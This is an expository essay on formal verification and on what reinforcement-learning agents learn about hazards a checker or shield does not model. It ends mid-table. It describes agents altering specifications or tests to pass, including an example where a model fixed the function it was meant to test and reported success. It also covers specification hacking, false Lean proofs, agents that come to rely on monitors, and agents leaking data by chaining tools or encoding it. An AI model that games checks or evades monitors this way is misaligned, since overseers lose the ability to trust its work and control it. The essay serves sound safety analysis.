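# What agents learn about the hazards a formal checker does not model

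## What a formal checker proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or other system has a precisely stated property, with a machine checking the proof. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, traces the idea to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others developed logical methods for reasoning about programs. The work was so laborious that for decades people applied it only to a few kinds of critical software, such as operating system kernels, compilers and cryptography. Language models can now write many of the proofs. Developers have also begun to use the proving tools on AI agents, to score them during training or to stop them from acting dangerously. But a proof covers only what someone described to the tool, so it is an open question what an agent trained with such a tool learns about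 the dangers no one described.

A *formal checker* is a tool that proves or disproves that an artifact or action satisfies a stated property in every case its model allows. The *specification* is the formal statement of the properties. The *environment model* is the formal description of the world, or of the surrounding software, that the proof assumes. It describes, for example, which inputs a program can receive and how memory behaves, or how far the wind can push a drone. The checker's answer is its *verdict*. A *hazard* is a state or behavior that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone has written it down.

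Tan lists five outcomes for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker: the text does not parse, it does not compile, the proof fails, the checker runs out of time, or the program verifies. Only the last is a proof, and a failed proof does not show that the program is wrong. According to Dafny's tutorial, the two main causes of a verification error are that the code and the specification disagree or that the tool is not powerful enough to find a proof. A rejection is therefore much less informative than an acceptance.

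### Every case and some cases

Most software is tested rather than formally verified. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization* that testing covers finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all possible ones. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible input pairs, far too many to test.

A finite proof can cover unlimited cases because it argues about the program's structure. Tan's example is a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, with the specification that the result *s* equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2 after *i* steps. The checker must then prove three things.

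- The invariant holds at the start, where *i* and *s* are both 0.
- One more step preserves it, since *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2.
- When the loop stops, *i* = *n*, and the invariant turns into the specification.

That proves the claim for every *n*. Dafny turns a program into many small claims like this, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver.

Testing still has one advantage over a proof, which establishes only the properties stated in its specification. A test runs the real program on a real machine, so the tester may notice a problem nobody thought to check for, such as the program taking an hour or filling the disk.

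### The verification relation

Call the artifact *a*, the specification that the checker receives *S*, the environment model *E*, and the trusted base *T*. The *trusted base* is the code, hardware and tools that the proof assumes to be correct without proving it. Then:

> If the checker accepts *a*, then *a* satisfies *S*, provided that *E* and *T* are correct.

Let *S\** be the intended specification, meaning what the people who asked for the artifact want from it. It does not follow that *a* satisfies *S\**. Tan makes the same distinction for Dafny, where a verified file satisfies the given specification, which may not match the intended one.

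*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write specifications, calls a specification faithful if it accepts exactly the behavior that the informal description of the task allows. Faithfulness is hard to establish because *S\**, the intended specification, usually exists only in someone's head. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader would return 1, 2, 3, 4 and another would return 1, 3, 4, dropping the repeated number altogether. Each reading can be written as a formal specification, and a checker can prove a program correct against either. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A better checker would not remove the problem, because comparing the written specification *S* with *S\** by machine would require a formal *S\**, and anyone who had one would use it as the specification.

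The proviso about *E* and *T* matters just as much, as seL4 shows. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the innermost layer of software on a computer, and its developers have proved that its C code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists their assumptions. The trusted base includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The environment model assumes that the hardware works as described and that no attached device bypasses the processor to overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can travel, which the developers say is false. The proof leaves out timing channels, where an observer infers a secret from how long something takes.

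The developers argue that such assumptions are not defects, since a short explicit list is far easier to examine than many thousands of lines of code. That seems right, as long as somebody examines the list. But the list covers only the proviso. seL4's FAQ adds that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not include, which is again the gap between *S* and *S\**.

A programmer can also easily enlarge the trusted base. According to Dafny's reference manual, a programmer can write an "assume" statement, which the checker takes as true without proof, or mark a method as external, which makes the checker rely on the method's specification without access to its code. If the assumption is false, everything proved from it may be false too.

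A *coverage gap* is a hazard that the checker's verdict gives no information about. It can come from the specification, the environment model or the trusted base.

### An example: the larger of two numbers

Suppose a hospital program has two rules that each give a minimum dose of a drug, and it needs the larger of the two. A programmer writes this Dafny method, where "nat" means a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and "ensures" introduces a postcondition, a statement that must be true whenever the method returns:

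```
method Max(a: nat, b: nat) returns (c: nat)
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
{
  if a >= b { c := a; } else { c := b; }
}
```

Dafny accepts the method, proving that for every pair of natural numbers, the result is at least as large as each input. Dafny also proves by default that the method always finishes and never hits a run-time error such as a division by zero.

This is much more than any test could show, and the body happens to be right. But the proof doesn't establish any of the following.

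- **The result is one of the inputs.** Replace the body with `c := a + b;` and Dafny accepts that too, because the sum of two natural numbers is at least as large as either. For doses of 40 and 50 the method now returns 90. Dafny's tutorial makes the same point with an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative: a body that always returns 0 passes.
- **How long the method takes.** Dafny proves that it finishes, not that it finishes soon. The tutorial defines the Fibonacci numbers by a function that would be extremely slow to run, then explains that Dafny can prove a fast version equal to it. The two agree on every value, and values are all that the specification mentions.
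- **What the method writes to a log.** Add a line that prints both doses and the verdict stays the same. The reference manual explains that the checker makes sure each printed expression is well defined and otherwise ignores the print statement. By default it doesn't track printing at all, though a programmer can switch tracking on.

The first omission also affects code that calls Max. When Dafny checks a method call, it uses the method's postconditions and ignores its body. Max's postconditions require only that the result be at least as large as each input, so even with the correct body in place, the hospital's programmer could not prove that the dose is one of the two that the rules produced.

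Max needs one more postcondition, requiring the result to equal one of the inputs. Dafny then rejects the sum. *Getting Started with Dafny*, a set of University of Maryland course notes, shows a method for the smaller of two numbers, first with the weak postcondition alone and then with the equivalent second one added. The stronger specification still leaves out the running time and the log. Whether either omission matters can't be determined from the method or its proof, because it depends on the hospital, for example on whether a pump is waiting for the answer and who can read the log.

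### Where a checker meets a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward by making actions that brought more reward more likely. A language model's actions are the successive pieces of text it writes, and the reward often comes only for the finished answer. To learn that something is bad, an agent therefore usually has to do it at least a few times, and the reward has to be lower when it does.

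A checker can supply the reward, act as a shield between the agent and its environment, or serve as a gate before release. The agent's experience is quite different in each case.

When a checker supplies the training reward, its verdict on the agent's program becomes a number. In Tan's first experiment, the model made eight attempts at each task. An attempt earned 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise, and an automatic filter gave 0 to attempts that tampered with the specification. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. For example, suppose the reward were simply 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else, and three of eight attempts at Max verified: the correct body, the sum, and a correct body that also prints the doses. The group's average would be 0.375. Each of the three would score 0.625 above it, so training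 would reinforce them equally.

The feedback can be much richer than a single number. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model work against a live checker for up to 20 turns. The model read which obligations failed and where, and received partial credit for the share it had proved. They sorted obligations into postconditions, preconditions, loop invariants, termination, and safety conditions such as array bounds. An agent in this setup repeatedly gets detailed feedback on its mistakes on checked properties, but the checker cannot report any other kind of mistake.

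**As a shield.** A *shield* is a checker that runs beside an agent and blocks or replaces actions that could violate a stated property. (Control engineers call such a monitor run time assurance.) Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a map from each state to the set of actions it allows there. To build one, the designer computes the risk of taking action *a* in state *s*, looking *h* steps ahead:

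> risk(*s*, *a*, *h*) = Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · risk(*s′*, *h* − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. P is the environment model's probability of reaching *s′*, and risk(*s′*, *h* − 1) is the chance of a violation from there if the agent acts as safely as it can. The shield allows the action if the risk is at or below a threshold. Everything in the calculation comes from the specification or the model, so if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, warns of this and adds that an agent can exceed the overall risk limit for a run by taking a small permitted risk at every step.

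A shielded agent never sees what a blocked action would have done. The overview describes a simulated drone that had to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone, which was modeled as trying to hit it. Without a shield, the agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after some had occurred. With the shield, it never collided and learned the delivery task in a fraction of the time, because the shield handled the hard part, which was avoiding the other drone. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts this as a benefit because the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error.

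The drawback of shielding is that the agent may never learn caution itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) states that if the shield always replaces an agent's unsafe actions, the agent does not have to learn to avoid them, so the shield must stay on after training. The designer can also have the shield attach a penalty to each action it blocks. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared training with and without such penalties and found that agents that got no feedback about blocked actions failed to learn the safety constraints, which became clear once the shield was turned off.

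A shield overrides an action only if, according to its model, the action could violate the property the shield enforces. The agent explores all other actions as if there were no shield, so it can still run into a hazard that the shield's designer left out. Whether it learns from that depends on the reward.

A checker acts as a gate when it checks finished work and blocks whatever fails. Dafny does this for ordinary programmers, since it won't compile a program until the proofs succeed. Ma and colleagues note that almost all systems that pair language models with checkers work in roughly this way, calling the checker after training and leaving the model unchanged. The agent may get an error message and try again, but it had no contact with the checker during training and carries no lesson over to the next task.

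An agent that gets a shield only after training is in much the same position. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that such agents performed worse than agents that trained behind a shield. The agents shielded only after training had sometimes learned an unsafe strategy that the shield then kept interrupting.

A checker that filters a model's outputs also affects what the model learns once its verdicts are used in training. Tan describes SAFE, a system for the Rust checker Verus, which uses outputs that passed the checker as training examples for the next round. A model trained this way learns from the checker's verdicts and from whatever else the accepted programs do.

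## How a hazard can fall outside a check

There are five kinds of coverage gap. A specification can leave something out, as the Max method's specification leaves out printing, or be too loose, as the same specification is about the result. It can also state the wrong requirement. A proof can depend on a false description of the world or on faulty tools.

- A *missing property*: the specification does not mention the harm, as with what Max writes to its log.
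- A *weak property*: the specification mentions the right thing but also accepts harmful behavior. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of leftpad, a function that pads text to a given width. Programmers have proved that their versions return the right number of characters, but users want text that lines up on the screen. Some Unicode characters take up no width of their own, so the padding can come out too short.
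- A *wrong property*: the specification demands the wrong behavior. If Max's programmer typed ≤ instead of ≥, Dafny would reject the correct method and accept one that always returns 0. This happens in serious software too, and Symbolic Software (2026) reports a wrong specification function in the cryptographic library libcrux.
- A *false environment model*: the proof describes the surroundings incorrectly. A proof may assume that a stored value stays the same until the program changes it. RowHammer attacks break that assumption by accessing one part of a memory chip so often that bits flip nearby. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* calls RowHammer an attack on our understanding of the chip.
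- A *fault in the trusted base*: something the proof relies on, but doesn't describe, goes wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which AI agents built verified checkers, warns that a checker with verified logic is no use if its output code prints the wrong verdict.

A weak property accepts every correct program and some incorrect ones, while a wrong property rejects at least one correct program. A missing property is the extreme case of a weak one, but it is harder to find because a reviewer has no written postcondition to check for incorrect programs that satisfy it.

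The environment model and the trusted base are harder to tell apart, because an operating system or a processor can belong to either. Which one it belongs to depends on whether the proof contains a formal description of it.

*Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that a test program for a software library never crashes, for any input under 64 MB and any response that a formal model of Linux allows. If the real Linux responded differently, the model would be false. Most proofs about programs contain no such model and rely on the operating system, which puts it in the trusted base.

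By this rule, a famous bug in binary search came from a false environment model. Programmers had argued informally that the algorithm was correct for unlimited integers, but a computer's integers have a maximum size, so a large enough sum overflows. Computer Things classifies the bug as a case of wrong properties, but says one could equally blame a broken assumption.

Such gaps occur in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, including some that crashed servers. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's course notes on that paper, points to the interface between verified and unverified parts, where a system may make wrong assumptions about the software it relies on.

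### lean-zip

Lean is a programming language that is also a formal checker. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of every proof. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, to Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, describes the work in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). With little human guidance, the AI wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it and proved theorems about it. The result is called lean-zip, and its main theorem covers a round trip:

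> decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*, for every compression level *l* and every sequence *d* of fewer than 2^30 bytes (1 GB)

De Moura says the size limit is a by-product of how the AI built the proof. The original theorem would hold even if every file above that limit came back corrupted. Lean's developers have presented a later version that replaces the limit with a maximum output size chosen by the caller.

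The theorem is also weaker than it looks for small files. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same. Running zlib's own tests guards against that. More seriously, the theorem covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it does not cover other data an attacker might send.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. The author removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library and wrote 48 attack files based on known zlib vulnerabilities. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code in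 105,823,818 executions.

That is strong evidence of memory safety, but the round-trip theorem probably contributed little to it, since much of the attack used hostile input that the theorem does not cover. The agent credited Lean's type system, which also protects code that has no theorems. The result is little evidence that lean-zip's output is always right, because the tools tested for crashes and memory errors.

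The agent found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of each compressed entry, and lean-zip's archive parser requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The parser had no theorems, so this gap is a missing property. Closing it would take quite a specific theorem. A proof that the parser correctly extracts every valid archive would not have ruled out this crash, because the file that caused it is not valid.

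The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + *n*, but 64-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2^64, so when *n* = 2^64 − 1 it allocates only 23 bytes. The program then tries to read up to *n* bytes into that space. This is a fault in the trusted base, which, according to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, includes the compiler and the runtime when someone runs verified Lean code as a native program. The round-trip theorem is still true of the functions as Lean defines them, but the runtime could fail to carry out those definitions. Lean's April 2026 release notes record a fix.

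A single file could exploit both gaps. A ZIP header that gave the largest possible size was enough to trigger the runtime overflow. A proof that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains would have prevented this, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the overflow.

### False proofs and altered specifications

A coverage gap can exist even when the proof is valid. The checker, which is also part of the trusted base, can accept an invalid proof. This is a different failure from a coverage gap because even the properties that the specification covers may then be false.

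In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which shows Lean's editor marking as correct a very short "proof" of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The "proof" used a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method would also prove false statements such as 0 = 1.

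Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. The proof used a command that runs compiled code and adds the answer as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. The kernel correctly checked that the theorem followed from its axioms, but this one was false. Lean includes the added axiom when it lists what the theorem depends on. The person writing the proof had enlarged the trusted base, much as a Dafny programmer does with an "assume" statement.

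Lean's kernel has also had bugs. Lean's July 2026 release notes describe one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Ramana Kumar discovered it and used it for a fake proof of the Collatz conjecture, though according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the proof could see that it was fake. Lean's August 2026 release notes list more kernel bugs, including one that OpenAI's internal models helped find. Computer Things wrote in 2025 that bugs in the prover are much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. That may still be true of proofs written in good faith, but AI models can now look for such bugs, and Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

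A second, independently written checker helps against false proofs, but not perfectly. One such checker, nanoda, was free of the July bug but shared one of the August bugs. Adding checkers does not help with a coverage gap, because even flawless ones would all accept the version of Max that adds the doses.

An agent can also get a valid proof of the wrong thing by changing the specification, for example by deleting a postcondition it can't prove. Tan's filter gave such attempts no reward. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging untrusted proofs, guards against this by checking that the proved theorem matches a trusted copy. An agent can change the program instead. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes how an early version of Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately flawed sorting function. It corrected the function, ran the test and reported that the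 test passed.

*Specification hacking* means satisfying the given specification, unaltered, without doing what its author wanted. In an example from Comparator's documentation, a challenge asks the agent to fill in a blank with a statement and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when that statement does. The author wants "true" or "false" in the blank, but an agent can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The agent has tampered with nothing and the kernel correctly accepts the proof, so the problem is that the specified property is too weak. Comparing the theorem with a trusted copy can't reveal this, and the documentation calls for an additional check, possibly by a person.

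### Timing leaks

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs that cryptographic code computes what the published standards require and never panics at run time. Like the seL4 proofs, these proofs do not cover secrets that leak through timing, even for functions that programmers designed to take constant time.

For those proofs, a timing leak is a missing property. It is also an *unmodeled hazard*, one that neither the specification nor the environment model represents. Not every coverage gap is an unmodeled hazard. For example, Max's specification represents the dose the method returns but restricts it too little.

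Someone could add the missing property, which in De Moura's version says that no branch may depend on the secret key and no pattern of memory access may reveal it. But this prevents timing leaks only if the key doesn't affect the running time in some other way. If the processor takes longer to divide some numbers than others, a program can satisfy the property and still leak the key, because the environment model is false. If the property holds for the source code but the compiler introduces a branch that depends on the key, the fault is in the trusted base.

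The same hazard can fall into different categories depending on the proof. Stating a property about the hazard may only move the gap from the specification to the assumptions, but that is still progress because an engineer can test an explicit assumption about a processor.

### Harm from combining verified parts

Some harm arises only from a combination of actions. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a confidential document, summarizes it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent has permission to use each tool, so every individual check passes. They call this permission laundering.

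*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general point with a small example in which a forbidden ability requires two others, A and B. Neither an agent with only A nor an agent with only B can reach it alone, but the two together can.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that approving agents one at a time can permit unsafe combinations. If agent P is safe with Q, and R is safe with S, a list of approved agents that permits both pairs must include all four. The list then also permits P with S, which may be unsafe.

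De Moura argues that when each component has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is guaranteed to be correct. This is compatible with the previous position, although the two appear to conflict. Proofs about the parts can together prove a property that the whole system needs, but only if the shared specification contains that property. In the case of the confidential document, each tool's specification may be perfectly good for that tool, but nobody stated the property that the whole system needs.

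ChainCaps supplies a property about the whole system by attaching to each piece of data a record of where it may go. When a tool combines data, the result may go only where all the inputs may go. If a confidential document may appear only on the user's screen, the same is true of its summary. The method assumes that its declarations, called manifests, are correct, so its protection depends on their quality. It blocked every attack with manifests written by experts, but only 27.3% of attacks with naive ones.

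### What an action boundary can express

It is hard to prove anything about how a language model will behave, but the ordinary software around it is easier to verify. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building AI agents. The framework turns a model's outputs into actions. The model can request four types of action, and the framework decides whether to carry out each request.

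Moon and Varshney represented the model in Dafny as a method with no body, so the proof had to cover every action the method could return. The proof therefore holds however capable or hostile the model is. It shows that the agent can read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps.

The method works for properties that Moon and Varshney call *boundary-enforceable*. A designer must be able to write the property as a formula Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), where *s* and *s′* are the system's states before and after the action, *a* is the action the model requested, and *e* is the resulting event at the boundary with the outside world. If the framework refuses an action, *e* is an event with no effect.

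Many serious hazards, such as deleting files, moving money, sending data to an unapproved address and tampering with monitoring software, require the agent to take an action that the framework can refuse. Truthfulness and manipulation can't be checked this way because they depend on what the agent's words mean.

Suppose the approved list includes a tool for sending messages. The policy proved for PocketFlow checks only that the tool is on the list. A stricter policy could check the recipient or reject messages that contain a particular password, since the recipient and the message text are both arguments of the action. An agent could still get the password past this filter by encoding it. And nobody knows how to write a formula over those arguments that separates harmful advice from good advice.

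A policy can also omit a hazard that is expressible at the boundary. PocketFlow's policy would let an agent read a confidential file in its workspace and then send a summary through an approved tool. A policy that tracked what the agent had read could forbid this. If the agent may use a general command line, the proof also gives little protection against what the agent does there.

The guarantee also assumes that every outside effect passes through the verified interface. If the agent can open a network connection some other way, the policy doesn't apply to that connection. Bugs in Python or the operating system are faults in the trusted base, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which limits the damage.

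Moon and Varshney also found a property that appeared to cover a hazard but did not. They had AI models write specifications for an agent that retrieves documents, using a template with a list of tool calls but no list of documents. When the model writing the property could not see the agent's code, it recorded each document as a tool call, and the proof showed that the agent read only approved documents. When the model could see the code, it left the list of tool calls empty because the template did not fit. The property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded calls, and it did not restrict which documents the agent read. Dafny and three automatic quality checks accepted this specification. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each list in a safety property can contain something.

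## What training teaches about checked and unchecked hazards

What an agent learns about a hazard depends on whether the reward registers it and whether the checker blocks it. The reward *registers* a hazard if the agent scores lower when it causes the harm, or when it tries to. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the world can learn four different lessons:

| | Reward does not register the hazard | Reward registers the hazard |
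|---|---|---|
| **Checker does not block it** | Neglect: the agent makes no effort to avoid it | The agent learns to avoid it if that costs less than the penalty |
| **Checker blocks it** | No harm while the checker runs, but the agent may depend on it | No harm while the checker runs, and the agent can learn to stop trying |

### How each lesson comes about

In a common kind of training, the agent keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, where the agent makes one choice and gets one reward, an average training step changes the score of action *a* in proportion to

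> π(*a*) · (*r*(*a*) − *r̄*)

Here π(*a*) is the probability of choosing *a*, *r*(*a*) is its reward, and *r̄* is the average reward under the current policy. Actions with above-average rewards become more likely.

Suppose action *a* also does harm that neither the reward nor the checker covers. The size of that harm does not appear in the formula, so every update would be the same if the harm were a thousand times greater. This is *neglect*, meaning that the agent makes no effort to avoid a hazard because the hazard has no effect on its training. Unlike a malicious agent, which would give up some reward to cause harm, a neglectful agent causes harm only when the harmful action earns the most reward.

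If the reward does penalize the hazard, *r*(*a*) falls by the size of the penalty, and the agent learns to treat this like any other loss of reward. In one test from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent crossed slippery ground beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

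A checker can block an action in two ways, and the agent learns little from either. The first is *masking*, where the checker removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A masked action has probability zero, so its update is also zero. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) derives this for a factory-scheduling agent and notes the odd consequence that training discourages a permitted action that turns out badly more than it discourages a forbidden one.

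The second way is to let the agent choose freely and replace the action if it is unsafe. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe what the agent then experiences. If φ(*s*, *a*) is the action that the shield actually carries out in state *s*, the agent's reward for choosing *a* is

> *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*))

When a shield replaces a blocked action, the agent credits the replacement's reward to the action it originally chose. If the shield brakes whenever the agent tries to drive into a wall, the agent learns to value driving into the wall as highly as braking.

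Oh and colleagues prove that, as long as the shield stays on, an agent that learns the best policy in the filtered world performs as well as the best policy that never violates the safety property. The proof assumes a perfect shield, which blocks every action that would make a violation unavoidable and no others. In their tests on a simulated car, a shield that simulated each action's consequences before allowing it had no violations in two tasks, over five training runs each. The theorem gives no guarantee for the agent without the shield.

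The remaining case combines a shield with a penalty. A penalty for the harm itself has no effect here, because the shield prevents the harm and the penalty never applies. The designer has to penalize the attempt instead.

### Two routes across a floor

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A earns a reward of 10. Route B is a little faster and earns 11, but it scratches the floor. The damage is a loss of 5 to the building's owner, so B is really worth 6, but nobody records the scratches. A shield forbids collisions, and neither route involves one.

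Say the robot starts by choosing each route half the time, for an average reward of 10.5. The formula gives A an update of 0.5 × (10 − 10.5) = −0.25 and gives B +0.25. The robot shifts towards B until it takes B on practically every trip. Its average reward rises from 10.5 to 11, while the real value of a trip falls from 8 to 6. A developer who looked only at the reward and the shield's log would see steady improvement and no violations. (Whether optimization makes unchecked harm worse in general is a separate question, on which there are formal proofs that effort moves away from unchecked qualities.)

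The shield can't detect the scratches. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* explains that a designer builds the shield's model by keeping only the features that matter to the stated property. A robot's position and speed matter to collisions but the condition of the floor doesn't, so the model omits it. This is sensible, since a smaller model makes the shield possible to compute. Unlike some shields, this one can't revise its model.

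Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for scratches to the reward. Any penalty above 1 is enough to make the robot learn A, so the developer doesn't have to know the exact cost of the damage. But a penalty below that cost can fail when rewards change. With a penalty of 2, the robot would return to B on a day when B's reward before the penalty was 13, even though B would then be worth only 8. With the full penalty of 5, it would choose A on both days.

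Suppose instead that the developer leaves the reward alone and has the shield forbid scratches. The robot takes A from the first trip and damages no floors. But with masking, the robot has only one route available, so it learns nothing. With replacement, choosing B sends the robot along A, so both choices give a reward of 10 and again neither score changes. The robot still prefers neither route. If someone switches the shield off, it will take B half the time, and if it is still learning, it will soon always take B.

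Combining the two solves this problem. If the shield forbids scratches and each blocked attempt subtracts 1 from the reward, choosing B yields 9 and the robot learns to choose A. It will then keep choosing A after the shield is turned off, at least until further training on the old reward changes its choice.

### How a shield can hide the hazards it covers

A shield can also remove caution that an agent would otherwise have learned. Suppose the robot comes to a blind corner. If it slows down, it loses 1 point for the delay. At full speed, it has a 5% chance of a collision, which carries a 100-point penalty. The expected loss is 5 points, so the robot learns to slow down. Then the developer adds a shield that stops the robot just before any collision, without reducing its score. The reward still includes the collision penalty, but the robot never incurs it. Full speed is now better by 1 point,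 so the robot learns not to slow down, even though the shield works as intended.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested for this kind of dependence in 880 experiments. Their agents learned to hold a pendulum upright or to dock one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the monitor enforced speed limits, one of which became stricter as the spacecraft got closer. The team trained agents in five ways:

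- with no monitor and no safety penalty
- with no monitor, but with a penalty for breaking a safety limit
- with the monitor alone
- with the monitor and a penalty each time it intervened
- with the monitor, recording its corrections as if the agent had chosen them.

They then evaluated every agent with the monitor on and with it off. The first four ways match the four cells of the table at the start of this section, so the experiment tests the derivation quite directly. For one type of monitor in the three-dimensional task, agents broke the speed limits this many times per episode, on average, with the monitor off:

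| | No penalty in training | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the monitor** | 153.5 | 0.9 |
| **Trained with the monitor** | 134.2 | 1.0 |

The penalty accounted for nearly all the difference in what agents learned about the limits. Agents that trained with only the monitor learned almost as little about them as agents that trained with neither. By one measure, they learned less. They were over a limit on roughly 70% of time steps, against 40% for the agents with neither, because their episodes were about half as long. This fits the blind corner example, although results varied a lot between episodes.

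The best-known result comes from the two-dimensional task with a different monitor. Agents trained with this monitor and no penalty docked successfully in 92% of episodes with the monitor on and in 34% with it off. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on a monitor, and that training with one always carries this risk. They add that whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed, the number that sets the chance events in a training run.

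In most of the pendulum experiments, agents did not come to depend on the monitor, probably because the ordinary reward already reflected the hazard. The reward fell as the pendulum leaned, and the episode ended if the pendulum leaned too far. Even agents with no monitor and no added penalty learned to stay within the limit. So a developer can't tell whether the reward reflects a hazard just by looking for a term named after it.

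### Penalties for relying on the shield

Hamilton and colleagues found that penalizing interventions made agents less likely to depend on the monitor but did not reliably prevent dependence. In the two-dimensional task just described, agents trained with the penalty succeeded 73% of the time with the monitor on and 46% with it off. This gap was smaller than without the penalty, partly because the agents did worse with the monitor on. With the monitor off, they still broke the speed limits about 148 times per episode, the same as without the penalty. With two other monitors, the penalty raised success with the monitor off from around 20% to almost 80%, but the agents still broke the limits more than 150 times per episode.

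The penalty may have been too small. Each intervention carried a penalty of 0.001, so the 108 interventions in a typical episode added up to a penalty of about 0.11, compared with a reward of about 1.8 for the whole episode. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger penalty. Its agents controlled a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small drone, and decided what to do and how long to wait before acting again. An agent lost 100 points each time the monitor overrode it, and could earn at most 18 points per step for everything else. With one of the training methods, the agents finished with no overrides in any of the three tasks. A penalty that large gives an agent a strong reason to avoid overrides, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove that its size was decisive.

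What agents learned also depended on the conditions of training. For the pole on a cart, an agent trained by another method normally triggered the monitor on 0.04% of steps. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass by 30%, the figure rose to 13.91%. The agent had learned which actions were safe for the original cart, and the monitor had to handle those that were unsafe after the change. The team also trained agents without the monitor, and these did worse, but that experiment also removed the penalty, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

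An alternative is to teach the agent to copy the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues' fifth way of training did something like this, but with one of their two learning algorithms, the agents almost never docked, and they could not keep the pendulum up once the monitor was off. The team thinks the monitor intervened so much near the safety limits that the agents never explored other options.

### Removing the shield

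The timing of the shield's removal also matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues trained agents in six small grid worlds where the agent could not see everything, such as a maze with hidden traps. Some agents had a shield throughout. Others had one for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, after which the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. An episode could contain at most one violation.

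| | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
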